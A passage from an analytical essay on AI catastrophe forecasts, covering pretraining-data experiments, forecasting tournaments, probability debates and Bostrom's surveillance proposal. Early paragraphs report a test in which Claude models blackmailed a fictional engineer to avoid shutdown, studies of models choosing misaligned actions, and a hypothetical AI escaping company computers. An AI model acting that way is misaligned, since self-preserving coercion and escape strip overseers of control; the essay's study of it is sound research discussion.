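| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models behave noticeably better, which supports the worry. Adding bad examples had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions. With two options, random choice would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time, so the 51% may reflect no preference rather than a learned preference for misaligned behavior. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered.

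Models normally go through further training, called post-training, before the public uses them. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, the one that had read extra stories of bad behaviour was less misaligned than the one that had read ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out. But when they added bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm survived post-training. The model with good examples still did best. Under a prompt that told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model that had read ordinary text.

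The researchers acknowledge several limits to the experiment. The models were far weaker than commercial ones and only picked answers, so the researchers couldn't observe actual deception or sabotage. They trained each version only once because of the cost, and didn't try the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. The filter also removed nearly everything about AI, from product news to HAL 9000. Forecasts of catastrophe are a small part of that writing, so the improvement in the second row doesn't show what they contribute.

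Anthropic has evidence from much larger models. In a 2025 test, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so a model acting as an agent in a dramatic situation fell back on what it had learned from web text about how an AI would behave. In a related test, a model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it was playing a character. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

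Kutasov and colleagues thought the model had "most likely" picked up its expectations from science fiction. Anthropic was firmer in public. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes a post on X in which the company said it believed that "the original source of the behavior" was internet text portraying AI as evil. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, leaves out "most likely". The experiments don't support that much confidence. Stories portraying AI as good reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't show that stories about evil AI caused it. Chats in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked even better, and they involved no stories about AI.

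Other work suggests that the effect depends on the setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measured how far bad behaviour spreads when a model learns it in one narrow area. Raising the share of misaligned examples in the earlier training data from 32.5% to 100% made little difference on an easy task but roughly doubled the spread on a hard one, from about 7% to 15%. The examples were bad answers rather than text about AI, so the result bears only indirectly on forecasts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's worry that the problem could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because human writing about superhuman AIs is so much darker. Hubinger later added to that writing with his September post about the chance that AI kills everyone.

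He was probably right to post it anyway. One more warning barely changes the training data, and a company that worries about such text can leave it out or outweigh it with better examples. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by only two to four percentage points. A government that never hears the warning has no equally easy remedy. The argument for keeping text out of the training data is stronger for details that a model could exploit, such as how its developers monitor its reasoning.

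### What audiences do with a warning

Critics often complain that talk of existential risk draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says present suffering fades into "background noise" while governments set up taskforces on hypothetical future systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were still more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

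This is strong evidence against the idea that worry is a fixed quantity, at least over the few minutes an online survey takes. It doesn't test Noema's complaint about governments. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a ministry with 20 AI specialists has to decide what they work on, and a legislature has limited days for debate. To test that complaint, someone would have to compare budgets, staffing and laws before and after the warnings became prominent.

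Hoes and Gilardi also measured worry, not what people did about it. The best large study of action is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), in which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented bleak facts about the consequences of warming to provoke negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But no intervention made participants do more of a tedious task that would get real trees planted, and several, including the bleak one, made them do less.

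If AI warnings work in the same way, people will share them widely but put little effort into acting on them, which would suit a campaign seeking publicity better than one seeking volunteers. The comparison is loose, though, because most people had heard about climate change for decades, while many have only recently heard that AI could kill them. Spending a few minutes on tree planting is also not much like voting for a party that promises to regulate AI. The effects on support for climate policy were small, at most 2.6%.

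Election forecasts are a closer parallel to a published probability of catastrophe. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that people were more certain of the result when a forecast gave a candidate's chance of winning than when it gave the expected vote share. A candidate with 55% of the vote might have an 85% chance of winning, which sounds like a landslide. In a game where voting cost money, people voted less when the forecast chance of winning was more lopsided. By the same logic, a P(doom) of 95% could discourage people from acting, and one of 2% could reassure them too much.

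Calling an outcome inevitable is the extreme case. Carissa Véliz, who thinks that many predictions are veiled commands, regards the word "inevitable" as a way of ending the conversation. Warburton quotes her paraphrase of what such speakers mean: "Don't question me, just accept what I'm saying as a fact". The election experiment somewhat supports her suspicion that certainty makes people passive. Soares's estimate that humanity probably doesn't have a decade left is less absolute, and he pairs it with a demand to stop. Researchers could easily test whether listeners remember the demand or only the estimate by giving people the same probability with and without a list of things that would lower it.

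### False alarms and warnings that worked

When people act on a warning and the predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether the warning prevented it. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on the problem. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the programmers had prevented a disaster, and others that they had invented the danger and charged for fixing it.

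After repairs, a day without disaster can't by itself show whether the danger was real. Suppose someone thinks the danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, disaster is certain without repairs, but repairs would prevent it nine times out of ten. Before the date, with the repairs made, she gives a 45% chance that the danger is real but the repairs prevent disaster, a 5% chance that it is real and disaster strikes, and a 50% chance that it is imaginary. When nothing happens, she can rule out only the 5% case, so her confidence that the danger was real falls from 50% to 45/95, or about 47%. Without repairs, the same uneventful day would have proved that there was no danger.

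Engineers knew the year-2000 bug was real because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Some failures still got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. Sceptics could point to countries such as Italy, which did much less to prepare and had little more trouble. Defenders of the repair work answered that those countries used software that its makers had already repaired, and depended less on old custom-built systems. Much of the work was probably necessary, and some of the money probably went on machines that would have been fine without it.

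Programmers could test for Y2K failures by setting a computer's clock forward, but testers can't run a superintelligence to see whether it would have escaped. Italy did little to prepare for Y2K, so it could be compared with countries that did more. AI may allow no such comparison, because a superintelligence built by one careless country could kill people in all the careful ones. Lazar faces a milder version of this problem when he credits researchers with limiting discrimination by algorithms, because he can at least compare companies that took their advice with companies that didn't.

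Forecasters could make it easier to judge later whether a warning worked or was a false alarm. They could write down beforehand which smaller failures they expect first if companies carry on as they are, and which they expect if governments adopt particular measures. If governments act and the failures stop, that would be some evidence that the warning worked. If governments do nothing and the failures never come, it was probably a false alarm.

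## Whether AI catastrophe can be forecast well enough to guide decisions

Small failures may eventually show which forecasters to trust, but governments have to make some decisions about AI before then, and people regularly offer them estimates of the probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology", argue that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They think people should also ask for evidence from anyone who gives a probability of extinction from AI.

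### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: point to similar past events, deduce the number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but a different choice might change a driver's estimate by only about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried reference classes such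 as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is evidence of whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

Theory can help forecast catastrophes that nobody has observed, such as large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show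 whether people could control such an AI.

The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They found little special knowledge in the reasons forecasters gave in a large 2022 tournament. For example, one suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity while cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

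A forecaster can do better than state a bare number, though, by dividing the question into steps. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, summarise how Joseph Carlsmith did this for the period to 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones at 40%, and the chance that some of the systems people used would then seek power and do enormous damage at 65%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so

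0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5%.

A reader who disagrees with the result can now see which step they dispute. But each figure is still a judgement, and small changes to several of them can change the result a lot. Lowering all four by ten percentage points would give 6.4%, less than half of Carlsmith's result.

### What a government owes the public

A government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't do so by citing a probability that the forecaster can't justify. Odds on a horse race don't need such an explanation, because nobody has to bet. The two appeal to the liberal principle that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing open models, which would burden many companies and users because of a danger they may not believe in.

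Their objection covers only public policy. They accept forecasting extinction as academic research and think it may help companies and other private decision-makers. They are also fine with forecasters continuing to publish, provided the forecasters explain their process and evidence. But they want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply ask researchers for a number and report the average.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people learn much from the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

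This is a strong argument against restricting AI merely because some experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. It is a weaker argument against restriction in general, because a government that allows dangerous research also imposes a risk on people who could reasonably object. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. That seems fair when an activity mostly endangers the people who choose it, but less fair when an accident could kill everyone else.

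They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented that their doubts should apply to this claim too, since it's a forecast about the same subject. Another reader contrasted AI with asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid if people do nothing, and then ask how much a mission to deflect it would help. AI poses no danger unless people build it, and companies make their systems easier to control partly because customers want that, so it's unclear from a P(doom) how much safety work the forecaster is already counting on.

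### Probabilities for events that happen once

Some critics go further and say that probabilities make no sense for events that can happen only once. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%. You can check this by drawing many times, but you can't rerun this century to see how often AI destroys humanity. Scott Alexander answers these critics in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on Astral Codex Ten.

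His first argument for stating probabilities as numbers is convenience. Suppose a team of engineers concludes that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. They might say the same about Pluto, or about the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. A space agency may want different plans for a 5% chance and a 25% chance, but "unlikely" could mean either.

People can check forecasts of single events by looking at many of them together. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a very successful forecasting team. When they give events a 17% chance, about 17% of those events happen, although each could happen only once. An oil trader who used their estimate of the chance that Congress would impeach President Biden would do better over many such decisions than one who made up his own. Alexander suggests that anyone who still refuses to call the number a probability can call it a "shmrobability"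 and use it in the same way.

This is a good answer to people who reject all such numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with it. They say they object to how little evidence forecasters have in this case, not to such numbers in principle. Someone's record of predicting impeachments is evidence about their forecasts of extinction only if both draw on the same skill. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't believe someone who had called many elections correctly and then announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

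Alexander also denies that people use probabilities instead of reasoning. He compares citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, a listener who wants the reasons can read them. But climatologists have long records of measurements and mostly agree. Equally qualified people disagree greatly about AI, and a listener who hears only Bengio's number won't learn that.

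Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about Mars, but points out that nobody is completely ignorant. Most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, and AI seems more likely to do so than a trivial invention such as a new nutcracker. This is enough to support a rough estimate, though a government might reasonably want more before it passes an expensive law.

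### The growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic itself prevented people from predicting the course of history. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Its core is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
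3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second line of Popper's argument matters most. Anyone who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Popper was attacking fascists and communists who claimed to know the laws of history. As a young man, he had briefly believed that socialism was inevitable and that everyone therefore had a duty to help bring it about.

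In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, the physicist David Deutsch says that nobody in 1900 could have predicted how people would produce energy later in the century, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could be a source of power. Even someone who had somehow learned about nuclear power might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because he couldn't have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed it. Deutsch therefore rejects Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. He accepts a calculated probability of an impact by an asteroid from the asteroid belt, because a good explanation supports it, but not by objects from more distant places that astronomers understand less well.

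Masrani applies the argument to AI by distinguishing laws from trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravity will still hold then. Forecasts of superintelligence depend on trends that can stop, such as the growth of computing power. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that forecasting climate change and forecasting dangerous AI differ only in degree. Masrani replies that only the climate forecasts use physical laws.

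He is only partly right about the climate. How warm the world will be in 2100 also depends on emissions, which depend on elections and inventions that nobody can deduce from physics. Climatologists therefore make conditional predictions about roughly how much the planet will warm if people emit a given amount of carbon dioxide. Popper explicitly allowed conditional predictions, so his argument doesn't rule out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". But AI researchers lack a well-tested law, comparable to the greenhouse effect, that connects building it to everyone dying.

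A forecaster can also give probabilities to discoveries without knowing what they will be. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that researchers will find a reliable method of alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if they do and 10% if they don't. Her overall estimate is

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%.

She doesn't need to know how the method would work, so she isn't claiming to know science that hasn't been discovered yet. Popper's argument therefore doesn't show that she has made a mistake.

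Deutsch would still object to the forecaster's estimate, because he considers it invalid to use probability in such cases, according to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a summary of one of his talks. That seems too strong, but his example of 1900 shows a weakness in her estimate. Someone in 1900 could have compared coal, oil and sunlight without thinking of uranium. The forecaster can add "something nobody has thought of" to her list, but she has little basis for deciding how likely it is or how dangerous it would be. She isn't contradicting herself, but she lacks evidence, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

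Deutsch also said in the talk that attempts to predict the unpredictable tend to be too gloomy. One reason might be that people can already imagine many of the dangers, but not the discoveries that will deal with them. Yet future knowledge can also bring new dangers. The same discoveries about uranium led to nuclear weapons, which nobody was worrying about in 1900.

Critics of forecasting also make forecasts. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, another of Walker's interviews, Deutsch says he sees no sign that AGI is coming soon and guesses that it won't arrive for a very long time. That guess depends on future knowledge as much as a P(doom) does. He would call it a conjecture that has survived criticism, but a minister would still need to know how much to rely on it. Pinker, a psychologist, is more sympathetic to numerical forecasts. He says that people who put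 numbers on their expectations and adjust them as news arrives regularly predict better than newspaper pundits, but concedes that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" they may just be picking numbers at random.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes deciding without probabilities by suggesting ideas, criticising them for as long as the decision deserves, and acting on the one that survives best. If more than one survives, he says people should keep going until only one is left. That works well in a seminar, but a minister may reach her deadline with two ideas left. She would then have to ask which is more likely to be mistaken and which mistake would be worse.

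These arguments can change minds. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is by someone who believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, until Deutsch's work persuaded them otherwise. But concluding from unpredictability alone that the risk is low would be the safe uncertainty fallacy. To be reassured, a reader would also have to accept some of Deutsch's other views, such as that an AGI would be a person and that letting it join society is the best way to keep it from becoming dangerous.

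### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 169 people to forecast disasters and try to persuade one another. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, usually up to about two years ahead. The participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

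Nobody could wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will say. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar and the institute give these median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
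|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The AI experts also disagreed with each other: a quarter gave a probability of 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

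Months of argument did little to bring the groups together, and the institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because there is so little evidence that could change anyone's mind. The format may also have contributed. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled long comment threads among mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

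The choice of participants may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this kind of selection inflates estimates. It could, but people who find the arguments for the danger convincing are also more likely to attend, so the attendance figures can't show which group was closer to the truth.

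Even the wording of a question can change people's estimates. In a separate survey, the institute asked members of the public about extinction, and people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, since they had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. That's plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

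People who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict others' answers, gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar and the institute caution that nobody knows whether people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future. Superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters' answers, possibly because they know one another's opinions.

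The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, but they agreed on where a little more money should go. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. They disagreed about how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to preventing nuclear war.

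### Wrong about progress, or wrong about catastrophe?

By mid-2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that participants had badly underestimated AI. Three of the questions concerned scores on standard tests of language models, and a fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

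| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that good forecasters consider unlikely sometimes happen, and these four results aren't independent, since the same advances in language models helped with all of them. But good forecasters would seldom be this surprised four times. The results also answer part of Popper's argument, because participants could put probabilities on advances that nobody yet knew how to make, although those probabilities weren't very good.

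The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the institute's fuller report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The forecasts about green technology show why we shouldn't simply trust the experts. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters had also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

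Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and assuming that the current trend would continue. This counts against Masrani's complaint about trends, though he only warns against extending them very far. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Combining forecasts helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but on the AI tests most people erred in the same direction.

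These mistakes don't show that the forecasts of extinction were also too low. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk again on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the earlier table because only some participants answered.) Judging by those answers, a superforecaster who is now sure that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise her estimate to about 1%, and the experts' figure would still be six times as high. Most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do, which mathematics tests can't settle.

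The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk. This is less surprising given that the participants most and least worried about AI had mostly agreed about the short-run questions. If two people make the same forecasts for the next three years, we can't use the outcomes to judge which of them is right about 2100.

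The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others are about American spending on computer research and the share of people in OECD countries who are in the labour force. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from everyone else in their views on existential risk. But these questions are about how fast AI improves and spreads, so we won't be able to tell from the answers alone whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate of the chance of extinction.

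Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of progress because people can check them, but they warn that the titles of forecasting questions often suggest a greater achievement than the definitions require. In 2024 more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought policymakers could learn very little from it.

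### What survival would tell us

Suppose that one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 and another gives 10%, and that we think each is equally likely to have the right number. If 2036 passes without a catastrophe, the first forecaster had given that result a 99% chance and the second 90%. The odds between them shift by

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1.

Our confidence in the first forecaster rises from 50% to about 52%. If both forecasters repeated their forecasts every ten years and the risk stayed the same, we would need 31 decades without a catastrophe to become 95% confident that the lower number was right.

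Higher forecasts are easier to test. If we began by thinking forecasts of 10% and 50% equally likely to be right, a decade without a catastrophe would raise our confidence in the 10% forecast from 50% to 64%. Such a decade would therefore be stronger evidence against Soares's estimate than against Hubinger's, but reaching 2036 without a catastrophe might not show that even Soares's was unreasonable.

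Survival tells us little, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions don't help with rare events either. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Another also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and most scoring methods penalize those errors only slightly. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher, we would need about a hundred million questions under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

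Their conclusion that nobody could detect such a habit of overestimating rare events goes too far, because it depends on asking mostly about ordinary events. If we instead asked the second forecaster about 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events, she would give each a 1% chance, which implies a 95% chance that at least one would happen. When none did, we would have good reason to think that she overestimates rare events. The harder problem, which they raised with elections and aliens, is that she might judge floods and plane crashes perfectly and still be wrong about AI.

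### A range in place of a number

Alexander asks for the chance of heads with a coin known to be fair and with a coin that may be biased either way. The answer is 50% for both, which he thinks is right because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. Suppose each coin then comes up heads ten times in a row. The fair coin's chance of heads on the next flip is still 50%. The other coin's chance is now 11/12, or about 92%, if we began by thinking every degree of bias equally likely. Both 50% answers were equally good for a single bet, but they didn't show how much we still had to learn about each coin.

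Some philosophers and statisticians would therefore give a range, which they call an imprecise probability. Someone whose probability for a major AI accident is 1% to 10% means that her evidence doesn't favour any number in that range over the others. If a ticket paid $100 in the event of an accident, she would buy it for less than $1 and sell it for more than $10, but do neither at prices in between. Someone with a single probability of 5% would buy at any price below $5 and sell at any price above $5.

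Probability ranges have problems too, even if they look more honest than single numbers for something as obscure as extinction by AI. Choosing 1% and 10% as the ends of a range takes as much guesswork as choosing 5%. A very wide range can also prevent learning. Suppose someone puts the chance that a strange coin lands heads between 0 and 100%, and includes even the most stubborn opinions about the coin. Some of those opinions will hardly change after ten heads, so her range will stay where it was.

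Alexander dislikes attempts to put probabilities on probabilities, which he thinks are well defined only in toy cases. He says people can ask him if they want to know how much evidence is behind his number. That works in a conversation, but not for someone who reads the number in a headline. A forecaster could solve this without using ranges by publishing a single number and saying what would change it. For example, she might say she would go from 5% to 15% if an AI system copied itself out of a company's computers and evaded capture for a month.

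Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters have a range of probabilities in mind, and that scoring methods push up the number they report. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Under the usual methods she does best by reporting the average, about 3.4%, although she thinks the risk is probably 0.1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value, 0.1%, may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. That may be right, but a government that wants to know how much loss to expect needs the average, because the middle value leaves out the possibility that the risk is 10%.

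A range of risk estimates is enough for a decision when the whole range lies above or below the threshold at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. If the threshold falls inside the range, the government needs another rule. If it always uses the top or the bottom of the range, whoever gives the most extreme estimate that is still taken seriously will decide the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many different estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether those policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

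## How much an uncertain catastrophe should count, and whose future is closed

A government that puts the risk of extinction somewhere between 1% and 10% still has to decide how much to give up to reduce it. Many people who fear extinction say it should give up a great deal, because extinction would close every future. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of *The Precipice*, quotes Ord's claim that extinction would "eliminate all possibilities but one". If we want to keep the future open, as critics of gloomy forecasts do, then a forecast that helps to prevent extinction does more good than harm, even if it narrows some people's imaginations.

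Maheshwari recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which one nuclear war kills 99% of humanity and another kills everyone. With today's population, the second war would cause about 80 million more deaths, an increase of only 1%. Yet it seems far more than 1% worse, because nobody would be left to recover.

She also finds an odd implication in Ord's reasoning that extinction is bad because it destroys all the futures now open to humanity. Those futures include centuries of war, genocide and mass suffering, so extinction would be bad partly because it prevents those horrors. She suggests counting only the good futures, or humanity's positive potential. Either change solves the problem, but somebody then has to say which futures are good, and people disagree about that.

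Bostrom's version partly avoids this. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he suggested that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, and should therefore protect their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. Longtermism is the view that the most important effects of today's major decisions are those in the far future. In *Dreaming in millennia* (2026), Wenzlhuemer objects that longtermists claim to know what will make life good for people thousands of years from now. Bostrom's argument is a useful reply because it doesn't require that knowledge. But he also hoped for a humanity with great powers and the wisdom to use them, and someone who would rather not have those powers won't see that hope as neutral.

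### Surveillance as a precaution

Critics answer that measures against a predicted catastrophe can close off the future too. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) provides a test case. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter everyone. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city regardless, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

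To show what might stop them, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems would watch the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers at monitoring stations could question the wearer or send police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's income. He also expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He thinks some black balls would also require strong global government, since one country that refused to take part could endanger all the others.

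Wenzlhuemer's charge that this kind of reasoning "casually justifies overriding" the present isn't quite fair to Bostrom, who declines to say whether such surveillance would be a good idea overall. He offers the danger as one reason for it, and says the strength of that reason depends on how likely a black ball is. He warns that despots could use the system, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reports that he conceded "huge downsides" when discussing the idea at a TED conference. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* opposes the proposal, but its author accepted in discussion that Bostrom argues for it only "pro tanto", meaning that other reasons could outweigh his.

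Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to dismiss and more worrying. Governments would need years to build a reliable surveillance system, but they might get only days of warning before a black ball appears. They might therefore have to build the system in advance and leave it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it could make tyranny more likely even if nobody intends to switch the system on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it. But even if no black ball ever appears, a prediction will have led people to build a system that could be used to control them, and they will have to live with it.

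*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions earlier steps in the argument: whether many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and whether we must assume that technology will keep developing. The second question matters for superintelligence because a ban on developing it would be easier to enforce than a ban on kitchen-table bombs. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, and inspectors can visit data centres without requiring anyone to wear a camera. But if better methods eventually let people train a dangerous model on a home computer, a ban would need something much closer to Bostrom's tags. Supporters of a ban should say how much surveillance they would accept in that case.

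### Lock-in as a loss on both sides

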